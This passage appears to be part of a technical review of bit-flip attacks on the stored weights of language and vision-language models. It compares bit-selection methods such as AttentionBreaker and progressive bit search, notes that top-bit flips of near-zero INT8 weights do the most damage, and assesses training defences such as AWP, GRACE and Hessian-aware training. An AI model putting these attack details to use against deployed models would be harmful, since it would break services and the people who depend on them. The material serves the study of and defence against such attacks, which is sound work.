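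No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured captions after deliberate bit flips. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) tests captioning in LLaVA-1.5, Idefics3, SmolVLM and Janus-Pro using a version of CIDEr, but it causes numerical errors while the model runs and leaves the stored weights intact.

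## How vulnerability differs between models and test sets

The captioning experiments used a separate bit search for each model and image, so it is hard to tell from them which models are more fragile. In the more controlled single-bit study, Wang and colleagues chose bits once, on a public language model, and then flipped the same bits in several vision-language models that use it.

### The same flips in nine models

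One study ran five bit selectors on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B and kept each selector's top 64 bits. DNL and its one-pass variant need no real text. The other three, progressive bit search, AttentionBreaker and GDF, used 16 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GDF comes from an earlier attack that finds vulnerable weights through unusually large activations.

A bit's address consists of the name of the matrix, the position of the weight in it and the position of the bit in the weight. For each address, Wang and colleagues restored the model, flipped that one bit and measured the accuracy, first in the language model and then in the three vision-language models that share it. They did not repeat the search on the vision-language models.

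The language models answered 1,140 four-option questions from MMLU. The vision-language models (VLMs) answered 300 open-ended questions, 100 each from TextVQA, VQAv2 and GQA, which asks about the objects in a photograph and how they relate. The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that removed at least half of a model's accuracy. A range covers the three VLMs that share a backbone.

| Selector | Llama-2 | Llama-2 VLMs | Gemma-2 | Gemma-2 VLMs | Mistral | Mistral VLMs |
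|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One-pass DNL | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| GDF | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

Vulnerability differs a lot between backbones. Out of 320 bit flips, 79 removed at least half of the accuracy in the Llama-based models, compared with 106 to 123 in the Mistral-based models and 5 or 6 in the Gemma-based models. AttentionBreaker was the most effective selector on Llama and Mistral, but only progressive bit search found flips this damaging on Gemma.

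Bit flips found on a language model also harm the vision-language models built on it, even though developers may train the backbone further when they add images and each model has its own INT8 scales. On Mistral, the bits AttentionBreaker found were about as harmful in all three vision-language models as in the language model it searched.

The three Llama-based models differ mainly in their image encoders. One uses CLIP's, one uses SigLIP's, and one combines SigLIP with DINO, an encoder that learns from images without captions. The counts in the table were the same for all three, whichever selector had picked the bits. But all the flips were in the language backbone, which still received intact image features. The result therefore shows that none of these encoders protects a damaged backbone, but not how well the encoders would survive flips in their own weights.

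The setup description names checkpoints of the first PaliGemma, but the results list PaliGemma 2. This discrepancy needs correcting before anyone repeats the experiment. PaliGemma 2 is probably correct, since the first PaliGemma uses the original Gemma and would not share addresses with Gemma-2-2B.

### The floor under multiple-choice scores

AttentionBreaker's results on Llama-2 are the oddest in the table. One bit out of 64 halves the language model's accuracy, while all 64 halve the accuracy of its vision-language models. Adding an image encoder seems to have made the backbone far more fragile.

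Perplexity on ordinary text suggests that the flips damaged the models' language ability about equally. It rose above 1,000 for 61 of the bits in the language model and for 63 in each vision-language model, from starting values of about 8 and 13. The difference in vulnerability therefore probably comes from the questions.

Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test, a floor that open-ended questions don't have. Llama-2 started at 47.1%, so falling to chance would be a relative accuracy drop of 1 − 25/47.1, or 0.47. To reach a drop of 0.5, the model would have to score 23.6%, which is worse than guessing.

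This argument works only if a damaged model can still get credit for guessing. If the scoring required the model to write A, B, C or D, a model that produced gibberish would score zero. Wang and colleagues do not state which rule they used, but their other results show it. For 60 of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits, Llama-2's most likely output was not an option letter on at least 90% of the questions. If those outputs had counted as wrong, its accuracy could not have exceeded 10%, a relative drop of at least 0.79. Yet the drop was below 0.5 for 63 of the 64 bits. The scoring must therefore have compared only the four option letters with each other.

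Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, correct for this with the share of above-chance accuracy that a damaged model keeps:

$$c=\frac{a_{\text{after}}-\kappa}{a_{\text{before}}-\kappa}$$

Here a is the accuracy and κ is the score from guessing. Applying the formula to the three language models shows how uneven the "half of the accuracy" threshold is:

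| Language model | MMLU before | Half of that | Above-chance accuracy lost at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 23.6% | 107% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 27.2% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 32.1% | 82% |

The last column would be 50% for a test on which guessing scored zero. Mistral can cross the threshold while it still has some ability left, but Llama-2 can cross it only by scoring below chance. The published figures are too coarse to correct fully for guessing, because they place 63 of the AttentionBreaker bits on Llama-2 somewhere between 23.6% and 42.4% accuracy.

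A second experiment from largely the same group fits this explanation. In *RegionAlign*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) rearranged where models store their weights so that one small block of memory held more damaging bits. They counted a success when flips in that block halved the task score or doubled the perplexity. In 15 blocks, flips succeeded against the rearranged model but not against the original or a randomly rearranged one, and 14 of the 15 were on tests other than MMLU. Five of their six language models started at 50.8% or less on MMLU, so halving the score meant falling roughly to chance or below. The sixth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 59.3%, and four flips took it to 29.1%, just past the threshold.

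A broken model can also score above zero on the open-ended tests. VQAv2 and GQA include yes-or-no questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would still get some of them right.

### Which tasks fail first

Correcting for chance can change the ranking of tasks as well as models. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of how easily tasks fail, and in nine of them the reported differences shrank, vanished or reversed. One of the reversed rankings came from a study by Huang and colleagues of random single faults in language models. In Wang and Bagci's analysis, two-option tasks lost 12% to 24% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 3.6% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

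Those figures seem to mix two kinds of fault. In Huang and colleagues' results, the losses on two-option tasks match faults in single calculations, while the GSM8K loss matches a fault in a stored weight. Using only weight faults, at whichever stage did the most harm, gives a different picture:

| Test | Score from guessing | Before | After | Points lost | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
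| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 1.7 | 4.9% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 2.2 | 3.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 5.0 | 11.8% |

The correction still reverses the order of BoolQ and GSM8K, but it doesn't show that tasks with written answers are more robust in general, because programming loses the most with or without it.

The correction also magnifies noise when a model starts close to chance, because the formula then divides by a small number. On XCOPA, a two-option test in less common languages, the three models averaged 55.7%, so losing about half a point counts as losing 9% of their ability. Huang and colleagues warn that noise dominates results with such weak baselines. The same problem affects the single-bit study, where the plain pretrained version of PaliGemma 2 answered only 26% of the 300 visual questions correctly, so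 a relative drop of 0.1 is about eight questions.

Even after the correction, choosing an answer seems to survive damage better than writing one. Wang and Bagci applied seven kinds of damage to eight language models, including random noise, deleted weights and quantization, and put the same questions in several formats. They describe each task's decline as

$$c\approx e^{-nh}$$

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. The typical n was 1.5 times as large for a written answer as for a choice between options. Damage that leaves half of the ability to choose therefore leaves 0.5^1.5, or 35%, of the ability to write. This is plausible, because choosing only requires the right option to beat a few others, while a written answer has to beat the whole vocabulary at every step. The result depends partly on the scoring. When Wang and Bagci assumed a guessing score of zero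 for all written answers, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models.

They also found that answers fail early if the intact model prefers them by a narrow margin or if they are rare in training text. If this holds for visual questions, models should fail on TextVQA before VQAv2, since a shop name on a sign is a rarer answer than "yes" or "two". The published bit-flip results can't confirm this. The single-bit study combines its three visual tests into one relative drop. *RegionAlign* reports tests separately, but a single flip took Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 60 to below 1 on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and from 88 to below 1 on TextVQA. FlipLLM also brought LLaVA close to zero on both of its tests. When every score is near zero, the results don't show which test the model would fail on first. The captioning results show no clear order either, since BLADE left more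 captions unchanged on Flickr8k with one version of BLIP-2 and more on COCO with the other.

It is also unclear whether a single bit flip makes tasks fail in the same order as damage spread across a network. A flip is even more concentrated than the removal of consecutive late layers, which Wang and Bagci tested. When they removed those layers, the order in which tasks failed agreed much less with the order under random noise, and in one of the three models they could measure, it didn't agree at all.

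### One answer to every question

Accuracy does not distinguish a model that gives many different wrong answers from one that keeps repeating the same answer. In the single-bit study, Wang and colleagues therefore also measured output dominance, the share of inputs for which a model's answer begins with its most common first token.

Most of the AttentionBreaker bit flips made the vision-language models give the same output for more than half of the questions. Depending on the model and test, 58 to 62 of the 64 flips did this in the Llama-based models and 53 to 60 in the Mistral-based models. The repeated output was often a line break or the end-of-text marker. With progressive bit search, some flips made Gemma-based models start most of their answers with "Thefe" or "feveral". The words "These" and "several" look this way in scans of old books, where a long s resembles an f.

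Dominance can be high without a large loss of accuracy. In the Llama-2 language model, progressive bit search found 64 bits. Flipping 18 of them made one output dominate, usually the letter A, and flipping 60 of them reduced accuracy by less than a tenth, so at least 14 made one output dominate with only that small loss. In Mistral, by contrast, at least 31 bits halved accuracy without making any output dominant. Wang and colleagues do not report the dominance of the undamaged models. None of the 64 harmless DNL flips on Llama-2 raised its dominance above 0.5, so the intact model was probably below that level, but it may already have favoured A.

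Some of the lost accuracy may come from models failing to follow instructions. The visual prompt asked for a single word or phrase, but several flips led the Mistral-based models to begin most answers with "The". GQA counts only exact matches as correct, so "The bus is red" would be wrong if the expected answer was "red". Wang and Bagci measured this effect in language models that had to write commands in a fixed format. They found that 68% of the errors caused by damage broke the format, and 77% of those still contained the right command. Scoring the visual answers separately for format and content would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from format errors.

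### Why Gemma did better

Wang and colleagues suggest that activation outliers, which are activations far larger than the rest, partly explain why the Gemma models withstood the flips better, but they did not test this. One example of an outlier is the channel in OPT-125M behind the worst random failures in *Rotated Robustness*. GDF uses activation outliers to choose its bits, yet only four of its 64 choices halved accuracy in the Llama-based models and one in the Mistral-based models. This result does not support the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because GDF searched only one block of each network.

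Other differences between the three backbones could also explain the result, so the comparison can't identify the cause. Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than Llama-2 and Mistral, its developers trained it differently, and the vision-language models built on it come from a different team.

Perhaps AttentionBreaker's search worked badly on Gemma. It found no bit there that halved the accuracy, but progressive bit search showed that such bits exist. The count therefore measures how many dangerous bits a selector found, which may have little to do with how many there are. The choice of search also mattered in other tests, on INT8 language models, where *SBFA* needed one flip and AttentionBreaker's search had needed three or four.

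The counts also do not rank the selectors fairly, because testing each bit alone puts progressive bit search at a disadvantage. This method picks each new flip on a model that still carries the earlier ones. If the first flip already breaks the model, the remaining 63 are chosen for a broken network and may be harmless in an intact one. This could explain why only two of its bits did serious damage in the Llama-based models.

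DNL was at a different disadvantage because it picks the largest weights. That makes sense for flipping floating-point signs but not for INT8, where flipping the top bit changes any weight in a matrix by the same amount, whatever its size. Of the 156 most effective flips examined in *RegionAlign*, 149 changed the top bit of a weight close to zero. DNL also searched only the first five blocks, and Galil and colleagues had found that its flips there barely affected Qwen3-4B. DNL's poor results in the single-bit study are therefore not evidence that an attacker needs data.

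The scale factors may matter as much as the architecture. In the single-bit study, all weights in a matrix share one scale, whereas Wang and colleagues gave each row its own scale in *RegionAlign*. In one matrix of StableLM2-1.6B, the largest weight was 0.11 in one row and 1.10 in another. A top-bit flip in the first row changes a weight by about 0.11 with separate scales, but by at least 1.10 with a shared scale. Developers often use a separate scale for each row or smaller group of weights, so the single-bit study may overstate the damage in such models.

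Studies also disagree on which part of a backbone is weakest. Huang and colleagues found that calculation faults did the most harm in the down-projection, the feed-forward matrix that compresses the signal back to its normal width, and the least in the matrix that expands it. They explain that expansion spreads an error over more numbers, while compression concentrates it. FlipLLM rarely selected feed-forward weights. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the weakest part depends on the measure. Yan and colleagues flipped bits in compressed Qwen and DeepSeek files, and accuracy was lowest, at 18%, after flips in the feed-forward layers. But those flips raised perplexity the least, to 34, while flips in the output layer raised it to 89. They nevertheless name attention and the output layer as the most sensitive parts.

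### Image encoders, text encoders and convolutional networks

There is little evidence on which CLIP encoder to protect. No published study appears to have flipped bits separately in the image and text encoders of a contrastive model and compared the results. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* finds clear differences in stability between text encoders from several model families, but it changes the wording of the queries, not the weights. The quantization results for retrieval cover the text encoder alone or both encoders together, so they don't isolate the image encoder.

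CLIP's image encoder can be either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The evidence on which is more robust comes from ordinary image classifiers and is mixed. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) exposed classifiers to random calculation errors. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, began to lose accuracy at about 3 errors per 10 billion bits, while the transformers Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24 did so at about 9.

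The order reversed when Galil and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the stored weights of ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152. The transformer collapsed after four flips, while the convolutional network kept most of its accuracy after ten. But other convolutional networks were far more vulnerable. RegNet-Y 16GF lost 74% of its accuracy after six flips, and two were enough to cripple MobileNetV3-Large, so knowing that a network is convolutional says very little about how well it withstands chosen flips. Random errors test how a network copes on average, whereas chosen flips test how much damage can be done through its most sensitive weights.

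A network's architecture also affects which of its bits do the most damage when flipped. In *DeepHammer* (2020), an attack on image and speech classifiers, most of the selected bits in VGG and AlexNet were in early layers, while those in ResNets were at both the front and the end. These networks would therefore rank differently if an attack or defence covered only the first few layers than if it covered every layer. The output module can matter just as much. Gao and colleagues found that robot-control models failed after 1 to 5 bit flips with some output modules, but only after about 100 to 300 with another.

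### Model size

Gemma-2-2B was the most robust of the three backbones even though it was the smallest. Larger models might be expected to be more robust, since each weight matters less. In retrieval, rounding did less harm to the larger CLIP model, but only two sizes were compared.

Studies of language models disagree about whether smaller models are easier to break. Yan and colleagues report that they are, although their abstract describes a "negative correlation" between size and robustness, which would mean the opposite. They applied flips in units of 500, which affect a much larger fraction of the weights in a small model. 500 flips affect about one weight in 3 million in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but one in 140 million in a model with 70 billion. A large model could therefore appear more robust simply because a smaller fraction of its weights was changed.

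Using the same error rate for every model removes this problem, but accuracy can then fall to chance for all of them, which hides any differences. *SANAI* (2026) includes tests of unprotected language models in which at least 1% of the protected bits would have flipped at random. Accuracy was at chance for every model, regardless of size, but perplexity reached the test's ceiling of one million in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and ranged from about 100 to 100,000 in larger ones. This difference has little practical meaning because all the models were useless, but accuracy alone would not have shown it.

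The effect of model size also differs between model families. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected faults into the instructions a graphics processor carries out. On two of its tests, larger Llama 3.2 models were more reliable, while larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models were less reliable. On harder reasoning tests, most of the larger models lost more accuracy. But they also started from higher scores and so had more to lose, which again makes raw losses a poor comparison.

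Differences in training data also complicate comparisons of model size, because larger models are usually trained on more text. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), language models trained without faults lost their abilities faster under errors if they had been trained on more data. Those errors occurred during calculation, not in stored weights. If the same holds for bit flips, a comparison of model sizes would need to keep the amount of training data fixed, along with the number format, the attacked layers and the share of bits flipped. No published test of vision-language models does this.

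## Training with perturbed weights

Developers can try to make a model tolerate weight changes by shifting its weights during training and teaching it to answer correctly anyway. AWP training, the best-known such method, aims to protect image classifiers against altered images. GRACE, a method from 2026, applies the idea to CLIP. Whether either method helps against a flipped bit depends partly on how the weight changes made in training compare with the change a fault makes.

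### AWP training step by step

AWP training began as a repair to adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images that an algorithm has altered to mislead it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* gives the example of a ResNet-18 that classified 84% of altered training images correctly but only 43% of altered test images. The gap was wider in networks whose loss rose steeply when the weights moved, so the paper proposed to reduce that steepness directly. Written out in full, the objective is

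$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\bigr),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|$$

The innermost maximization alters each image x_i separately, within a limit ε, to raise the loss ℓ on its correct label y_i. The next maximization searches for a single weight change v that raises the average loss over all the images. The minimization then adjusts the weights w to keep the loss low despite both changes. The two maximizations can't be swapped, because v has to raise the loss across the whole batch, while each image's alteration only has to raise the loss on that image.

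The bound on v is relative to each layer's weights because some layers have much larger weights than others, and a single absolute limit would be too tight for those layers and too loose for the rest. Scale can also move between layers without changing the network's output. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, one layer's weights can be multiplied by 10 if the next layer's are divided by 10.

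Each training step starts with the weight perturbation v at zero. The algorithm first alters the images in ten small moves, each in the direction that raises the loss. It then computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, moves v along it and shrinks v in any layer where it exceeds the bound. It computes a new gradient at the shifted weights w + v, uses it to make an ordinary update to those weights, and then subtracts v. For example, suppose a weight is 0.500 and v raises it to 0.510. If the update lowers it by 0.002 to 0.508, subtracting v leaves 0.498.

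One gradient step for v was enough, and it added about 8% to the training time. In the main tests, which set γ to 0.5%, a ResNet-18's best accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 test images rose from 52.8% to 55.4%.

Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss surface as much as an adversarially chosen change of 0.5%. A network trained to withstand random noise of a given size may therefore still be fragile in the direction an attacker would choose.

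Low curvature did not guarantee robustness either. Early stopping gave the flattest surface of the training methods the paper compared, but not the highest accuracy on altered test images, because the network had not yet learned the altered training images well.

### When larger perturbations hurt

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, limiting weight perturbations to sizes from one-eighth to eight times a reference value. Small perturbations improved the model's best accuracy on altered images somewhat, but large ones reduced it significantly. The 2020 paper reported a similar decline at γ = 2%, where the loss surface was flattest.

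Yu and colleagues suggest that a network has limited capacity, and that using more of it to withstand weight changes leaves less for handling altered images. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness don't support each other. But this experiment measured only accuracy on altered images, so it doesn't show how well the finished networks withstood weight changes. A developer worried about memory faults might accept lower accuracy on altered images if the model still worked after a bit flipped.

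They also found that weight changes computed from low-loss images were enough to stop the network from overfitting, while changes computed from high-loss images did not stop it and made the network less robust. Their own method therefore ignores any image whose loss is above a threshold when it computes the weight perturbation v. Early in training, when nearly every loss is high, it usually does not perturb the weights at all.

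On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's best accuracy on altered images to 58.6%, from 55.5% with AWP training. In a larger network, the gain was 4.3 percentage points against one standard attack on images but 0.8 against another, so part of the improvement may be specific to the first attack.

### How GRACE perturbs CLIP

*The Geometry of Robustness* (CVPR 2026) introduced GRACE, a method for fine-tuning CLIP. It is meant to produce a model that classifies ordinary ImageNet photographs well and remains accurate on altered ones and on kinds of images absent from the fine-tuning data.

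GRACE builds on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the inner dimension they share is called the rank. GRACE uses a rank of 64, so the correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 98,304 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

The weight perturbation is also the product of two thin matrices, with a rank of at most 4. A higher rank lets the perturbation combine more independent patterns of change within one weight matrix. GRACE gives the highest rank to the 20% of layers with the most curvature, intermediate ranks to the middle group, and little or none to the flattest 20%. It updates these ranks every 1,000 training iterations, using squared gradients to approximate curvature with little compute.

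The full training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{weights}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

L_task is the loss on unaltered images. L_weights is the loss on altered images under the worst weight perturbation the algorithm finds, within a size limit ρ. L_align is meant to keep three feature vectors together: the clean image's, the altered image's, and the one that CLIP produces under the perturbed weights. GRACE scales each vector to length one, arranges their dot products in a 3 by 3 matrix G and computes

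$$L_{\text{align}}=\sqrt{|\det G|}$$

This is the volume of the slanted box that the three vectors span, apart from a small constant added for numerical stability. The volume is 0.17 when every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.9, and zero when all three vectors coincide.

The volume is also zero whenever the three vectors lie in one plane. For example, L_align would be at its minimum if the altered image and the perturbed weights both produced the same vector at right angles to the clean one. A low L_align therefore doesn't guarantee that the features stayed close to the clean ones. This may cause little trouble in practice, because the other two losses would still penalize a wrong classification.

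The paper's abstract describes the third input as shifted images, such as sketches of objects that the model has seen only in photographs. GRACE doesn't train on such images. It uses features computed with perturbed weights instead, on the grounds that both lie about equally far from the features of ordinary photographs. The average cosines were 0.32 for perturbed weights and 0.35 for shifted images. However, this comparison doesn't measure whether perturbed weights and shifted images move the features in the same direction.

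### Where CLIP's curvature lies

GRACE's ranks depend on large differences in curvature between CLIP's layers, which the paper measured separately in ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. For each transformer block ℓ, it estimated the average curvature per weight:

$$\kappa_\ell=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H_\ell)}{\text{number of weights in block }\ell},\qquad \operatorname{tr}(H_\ell)\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_j^{\top}H_\ell u_j$$

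H_ℓ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the block's weights, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. Computing the whole matrix would take far too long, so the method estimates the trace from 750 random vectors u_j. It computes each product H_ℓu_j by differentiating twice, takes its dot product with u_j, and averages the results.

In all three models, curvature varied by more than a factor of ten between layers. In ViT-B/32, which has twelve blocks numbered 0 to 11, it was highest in blocks 4 to 8, with the peak in block 8. Block 8 also received the maximum perturbation rank of 4 during fine-tuning, while blocks 0 to 3 and block 11 stayed at rank zero throughout. *The Geometry of Robustness* states elsewhere that the late blocks often dominate CLIP's curvature, which does not match this pattern.

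These measurements suggest that, if the gradients are close to zero, the same small change to a weight should on average do more harm in block 8 than in block 1. But κ is an average over millions of weights, and an attacker needs to change only a few sensitive ones. Galil and colleagues found that targeted flips in the early layers could destroy several image classifiers, and GRACE leaves the early blocks of ViT-B/32 unperturbed.

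### What GRACE achieved on ImageNet

The main experiment fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and changed each pixel in the test images by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier methods for making CLIP robust to altered images. The last column averages CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images from three shifted versions of ImageNet and eight other datasets.

| Model | ImageNet | Altered ImageNet | Shifted and other datasets |
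|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.4% | 0.0% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% | 56.6% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 38.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% | 43.4% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 57.0% |

GRACE becomes robust to altered images without the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. PMG-AFT is slightly more accurate on altered ImageNet images but 16 points less accurate on unaltered ones. The pattern is the same with ViT-B/16, where GRACE scores 82.3% on unaltered ImageNet images and 32.4% on altered ones, compared with 68.5% and 33.6% for PMG-AFT.

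Accuracy fell on some datasets, which the averages do not show. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic renditions, CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.5% after fine-tuning with GRACE. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that are hard for classifiers, it fell from 32.7% to 20.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered both scores.

The abstract on CVPR's website reports an 8.9% gain on altered images, while the current version of the paper reports 13.5%. The 13.5% figure is the difference in percentage points between ordinary fine-tuning, at 8.95%, and GRACE, at 22.44%, on an average that the paper calls adversarial accuracy. The relative increase is about 151%.

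Even the 13.5-point gain seems to be miscalculated. The average combines three scores on altered images with one on difficult but unaltered photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning scores zero on the first three and 25.8% on the fourth, which averages 6.45%, not the reported 8.95%. The averages for all the other methods match this calculation. With the corrected baseline, GRACE's gain is 16.0 points. The abstract also reports a 10.8% gain in ordinary accuracy, which is likewise in percentage points but compares GRACE with CLIP before any fine-tuning. GRACE's ordinary accuracy is 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

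The paper also tested the components separately on ViT-B/32:

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | Shifted and other datasets | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| With feature alignment | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| With weight perturbation, ranks not based on curvature | 71.0% | 53.0% | 17.2% |
| With weight perturbation, ranks based on curvature | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
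| Complete GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

Matching the rank to curvature adds 5.0 points to the adversarial average. Feature alignment hardly affects that average but helps on shifted images and other datasets. The weight perturbation's contribution is harder to determine because L_weights also trains the model on altered images, and no row in the table uses only one of the two.

Another comparison suggests that training on altered images accounts for much of the gain in robustness. A LoRA version of TeCoA, which trains on altered images without perturbing weights, reached an adversarial average of 22.5%, within a tenth of a point of GRACE, but its ordinary ImageNet accuracy was only 60.0%. The weight perturbation may therefore do more to preserve ordinary accuracy than to improve robustness to altered images, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

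### What GRACE leaves untested

All these scores are for classification with intact weights. The experiments do not flip bits in the trained model. They also do not test caption or image retrieval, so they do not report Recall@K with or without a fault.

The feature measurements are the most relevant to retrieval. The cosine between CLIP's image features under normal and perturbed weights was 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees, so a chosen weight change can evidently move these features a long way. In the invented search example from the discussion of retrieval, a turn of 2.7 degrees in the worst direction was enough to change the first result.

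That does not show what would happen to a search, because if the damaged model re-encoded a whole collection, many image embeddings might shift together and keep much of their order. The paper's list of training settings also gives no value for ρ, the size limit on the perturbation, so readers cannot use it to compare such a change with a flipped bit.

### The trained range and a flipped bit

For AWP training, where the bound has a published value, an invented example makes the comparison possible. Take a 768 by 768 matrix whose weights average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is about

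$$\|W\|=\sqrt{768\times768}\times0.02=15.4$$

A bound of 0.5% allows a change with a norm of 0.077. Spread evenly over all 589,824 weights, that is 0.0001 each. If the largest weight is 0.2 and the computer stores the matrix in INT8 with a single scale, the scale is s = 0.2/127 = 0.00157. A sign-bit flip then moves one weight by 128 steps, or 0.20, which is 2.6 times the norm that training allowed for the whole matrix.

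| Change to the matrix | Norm of the change | Within the 0.5% bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip of the sixth bit (32 steps) | 0.050 | yes |
| Flip of the seventh bit (64 steps) | 0.101 | no |
| Flip of the sign bit (128 steps) | 0.202 | no |

γ would have to be at least 1.3% to include the sign-bit flip. The 2020 paper tried 2%, which is enough, but accuracy on altered images was already falling at that setting. Using a separate scale for each row would also narrow the gap between the size of the flip and the bound. In a row whose largest weight is 0.07, a sign-bit flip changes a weight by about 0.07, which is just inside the original bound. But no usable training bound could include a flip of the top exponent bit in a floating-point weight.

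A flip outside the bound won't necessarily do more damage than the changes made in training. By the first-order estimate, the worst change of norm 0.077 raises the loss by 0.077‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the norm of the matrix's gradient. The sign-bit flip raises it by at most 0.202|g_i|, where g_i is the gradient of the weight it hits. The flip is therefore worse only if |g_i| exceeds 38% of ‖g‖, which is a large share for one weight among 589,824. But the first-order estimate becomes unreliable for a change ten times the size of a typical weight. A flip inside the bound isn't necessarily safe either, because each training step tries only one direction.

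GRACE's low-rank perturbations have a similar limitation, because their size limit might exclude bit flips. Restricting the rank does not exclude them, since a change to a single weight has rank one. But in blocks with a perturbation rank of zero, the training includes no weight changes.

AWP training might still help indirectly. In the 2020 experiments, it made the weights in deeper layers smaller and more symmetrically distributed. If it shrinks the largest weights more than the typical ones, the INT8 scale will also shrink, and each bit flip will change a weight by less relative to a typical weight. Nobody appears to have tested this in CLIP.

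### Training methods tested with weight faults

Standard training methods for flattening the loss surface have done poorly at protecting image classifiers against flipped bits. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, compared several of these methods on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 21,840 weights in 32-bit floating point. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than 10% of the original accuracy.

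Ordinary training left 10,544 vulnerable weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is closely related to AWP training and also shifts the weights towards higher loss before each update, left 10,621. HERO, a method designed to withstand small, bounded weight changes, left 10,274, less than 3% fewer than ordinary training. One might expect such a small reduction if the harmful flips are far larger than the weight changes used in training.

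Low curvature can still be useful here. On the same dataset, Pranto and colleagues measured a curvature of 134 after SAM and 124 after ordinary training, so by their measure SAM had not flattened the loss surface. Their own method adds an estimate of the curvature to the loss, based on the 50 directions in which the loss curves most. It lowered the curvature to 87 and the number of vulnerable weights to 8,482, about 20% fewer than after ordinary training.

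Most of the improvement was in the final classification layers. Across their experiments, which also included larger networks, they report that the number of bits whose flipping destroys at least 90% of the accuracy fell by 20% to 50%. An attacker needed two to three times as many flips to do the same damage. This helps, but it doesn't stop an attack that originally needed only a dozen flips, and 39% of the weights in the small network remained vulnerable. CLIP also lacks the final classification layer where the method helped most, because it compares two vectors instead of assigning an image to a fixed set of classes.

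Training can protect a model better when the actual faults are known in advance. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) addresses stuck-at faults, in which a memory cell always returns the same bit. The method moves each affected weight to the nearest value that its faulty cells can still represent and penalizes the resulting error during training. The paper reports that a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights tolerates faults in up to 20% of its bits on ImageNet. If an attacker flips a bit after release, the developer has no chance to train around it.

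Random noise also responds well to training. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, studied chips that store weights as analog quantities and calculate inside the memory, which saves energy but makes every weight slightly inaccurate. They simulated this noise in a small vision transformer with 8-bit weights and activations, and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes:

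| Training | Low noise (0.05) | 0.10 | 0.15 | High noise (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in training | 86.3% | 64.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Weight noise in training | 85.0% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Weight noise and attention matching | 87.2% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 66.1% |

Training with noise made little difference at the lowest noise level and a very large difference at higher levels. For the last row, training also penalized differences between the noisy network's attention and that of a clean copy, because noise disturbed attention most in the last four of the twelve blocks. Yao and colleagues trained each network at the noise level used to test it, so these results show the effect of training when the developer knows the kind and size of the disturbance in advance.

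They also applied the method to CLIP ViT-B/32 with Flickr30K, and report improvements over the corresponding noise-training methods across vision, language and multimodal models. This brings weight-noise training closer to image-text retrieval than GRACE does. But the noise is random. LLaVA withstood thousands of random flips but not seven chosen ones, so a CLIP model that tolerates analog noise well would still need a separate test against chosen flips.

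## Protecting and checking deployed weights

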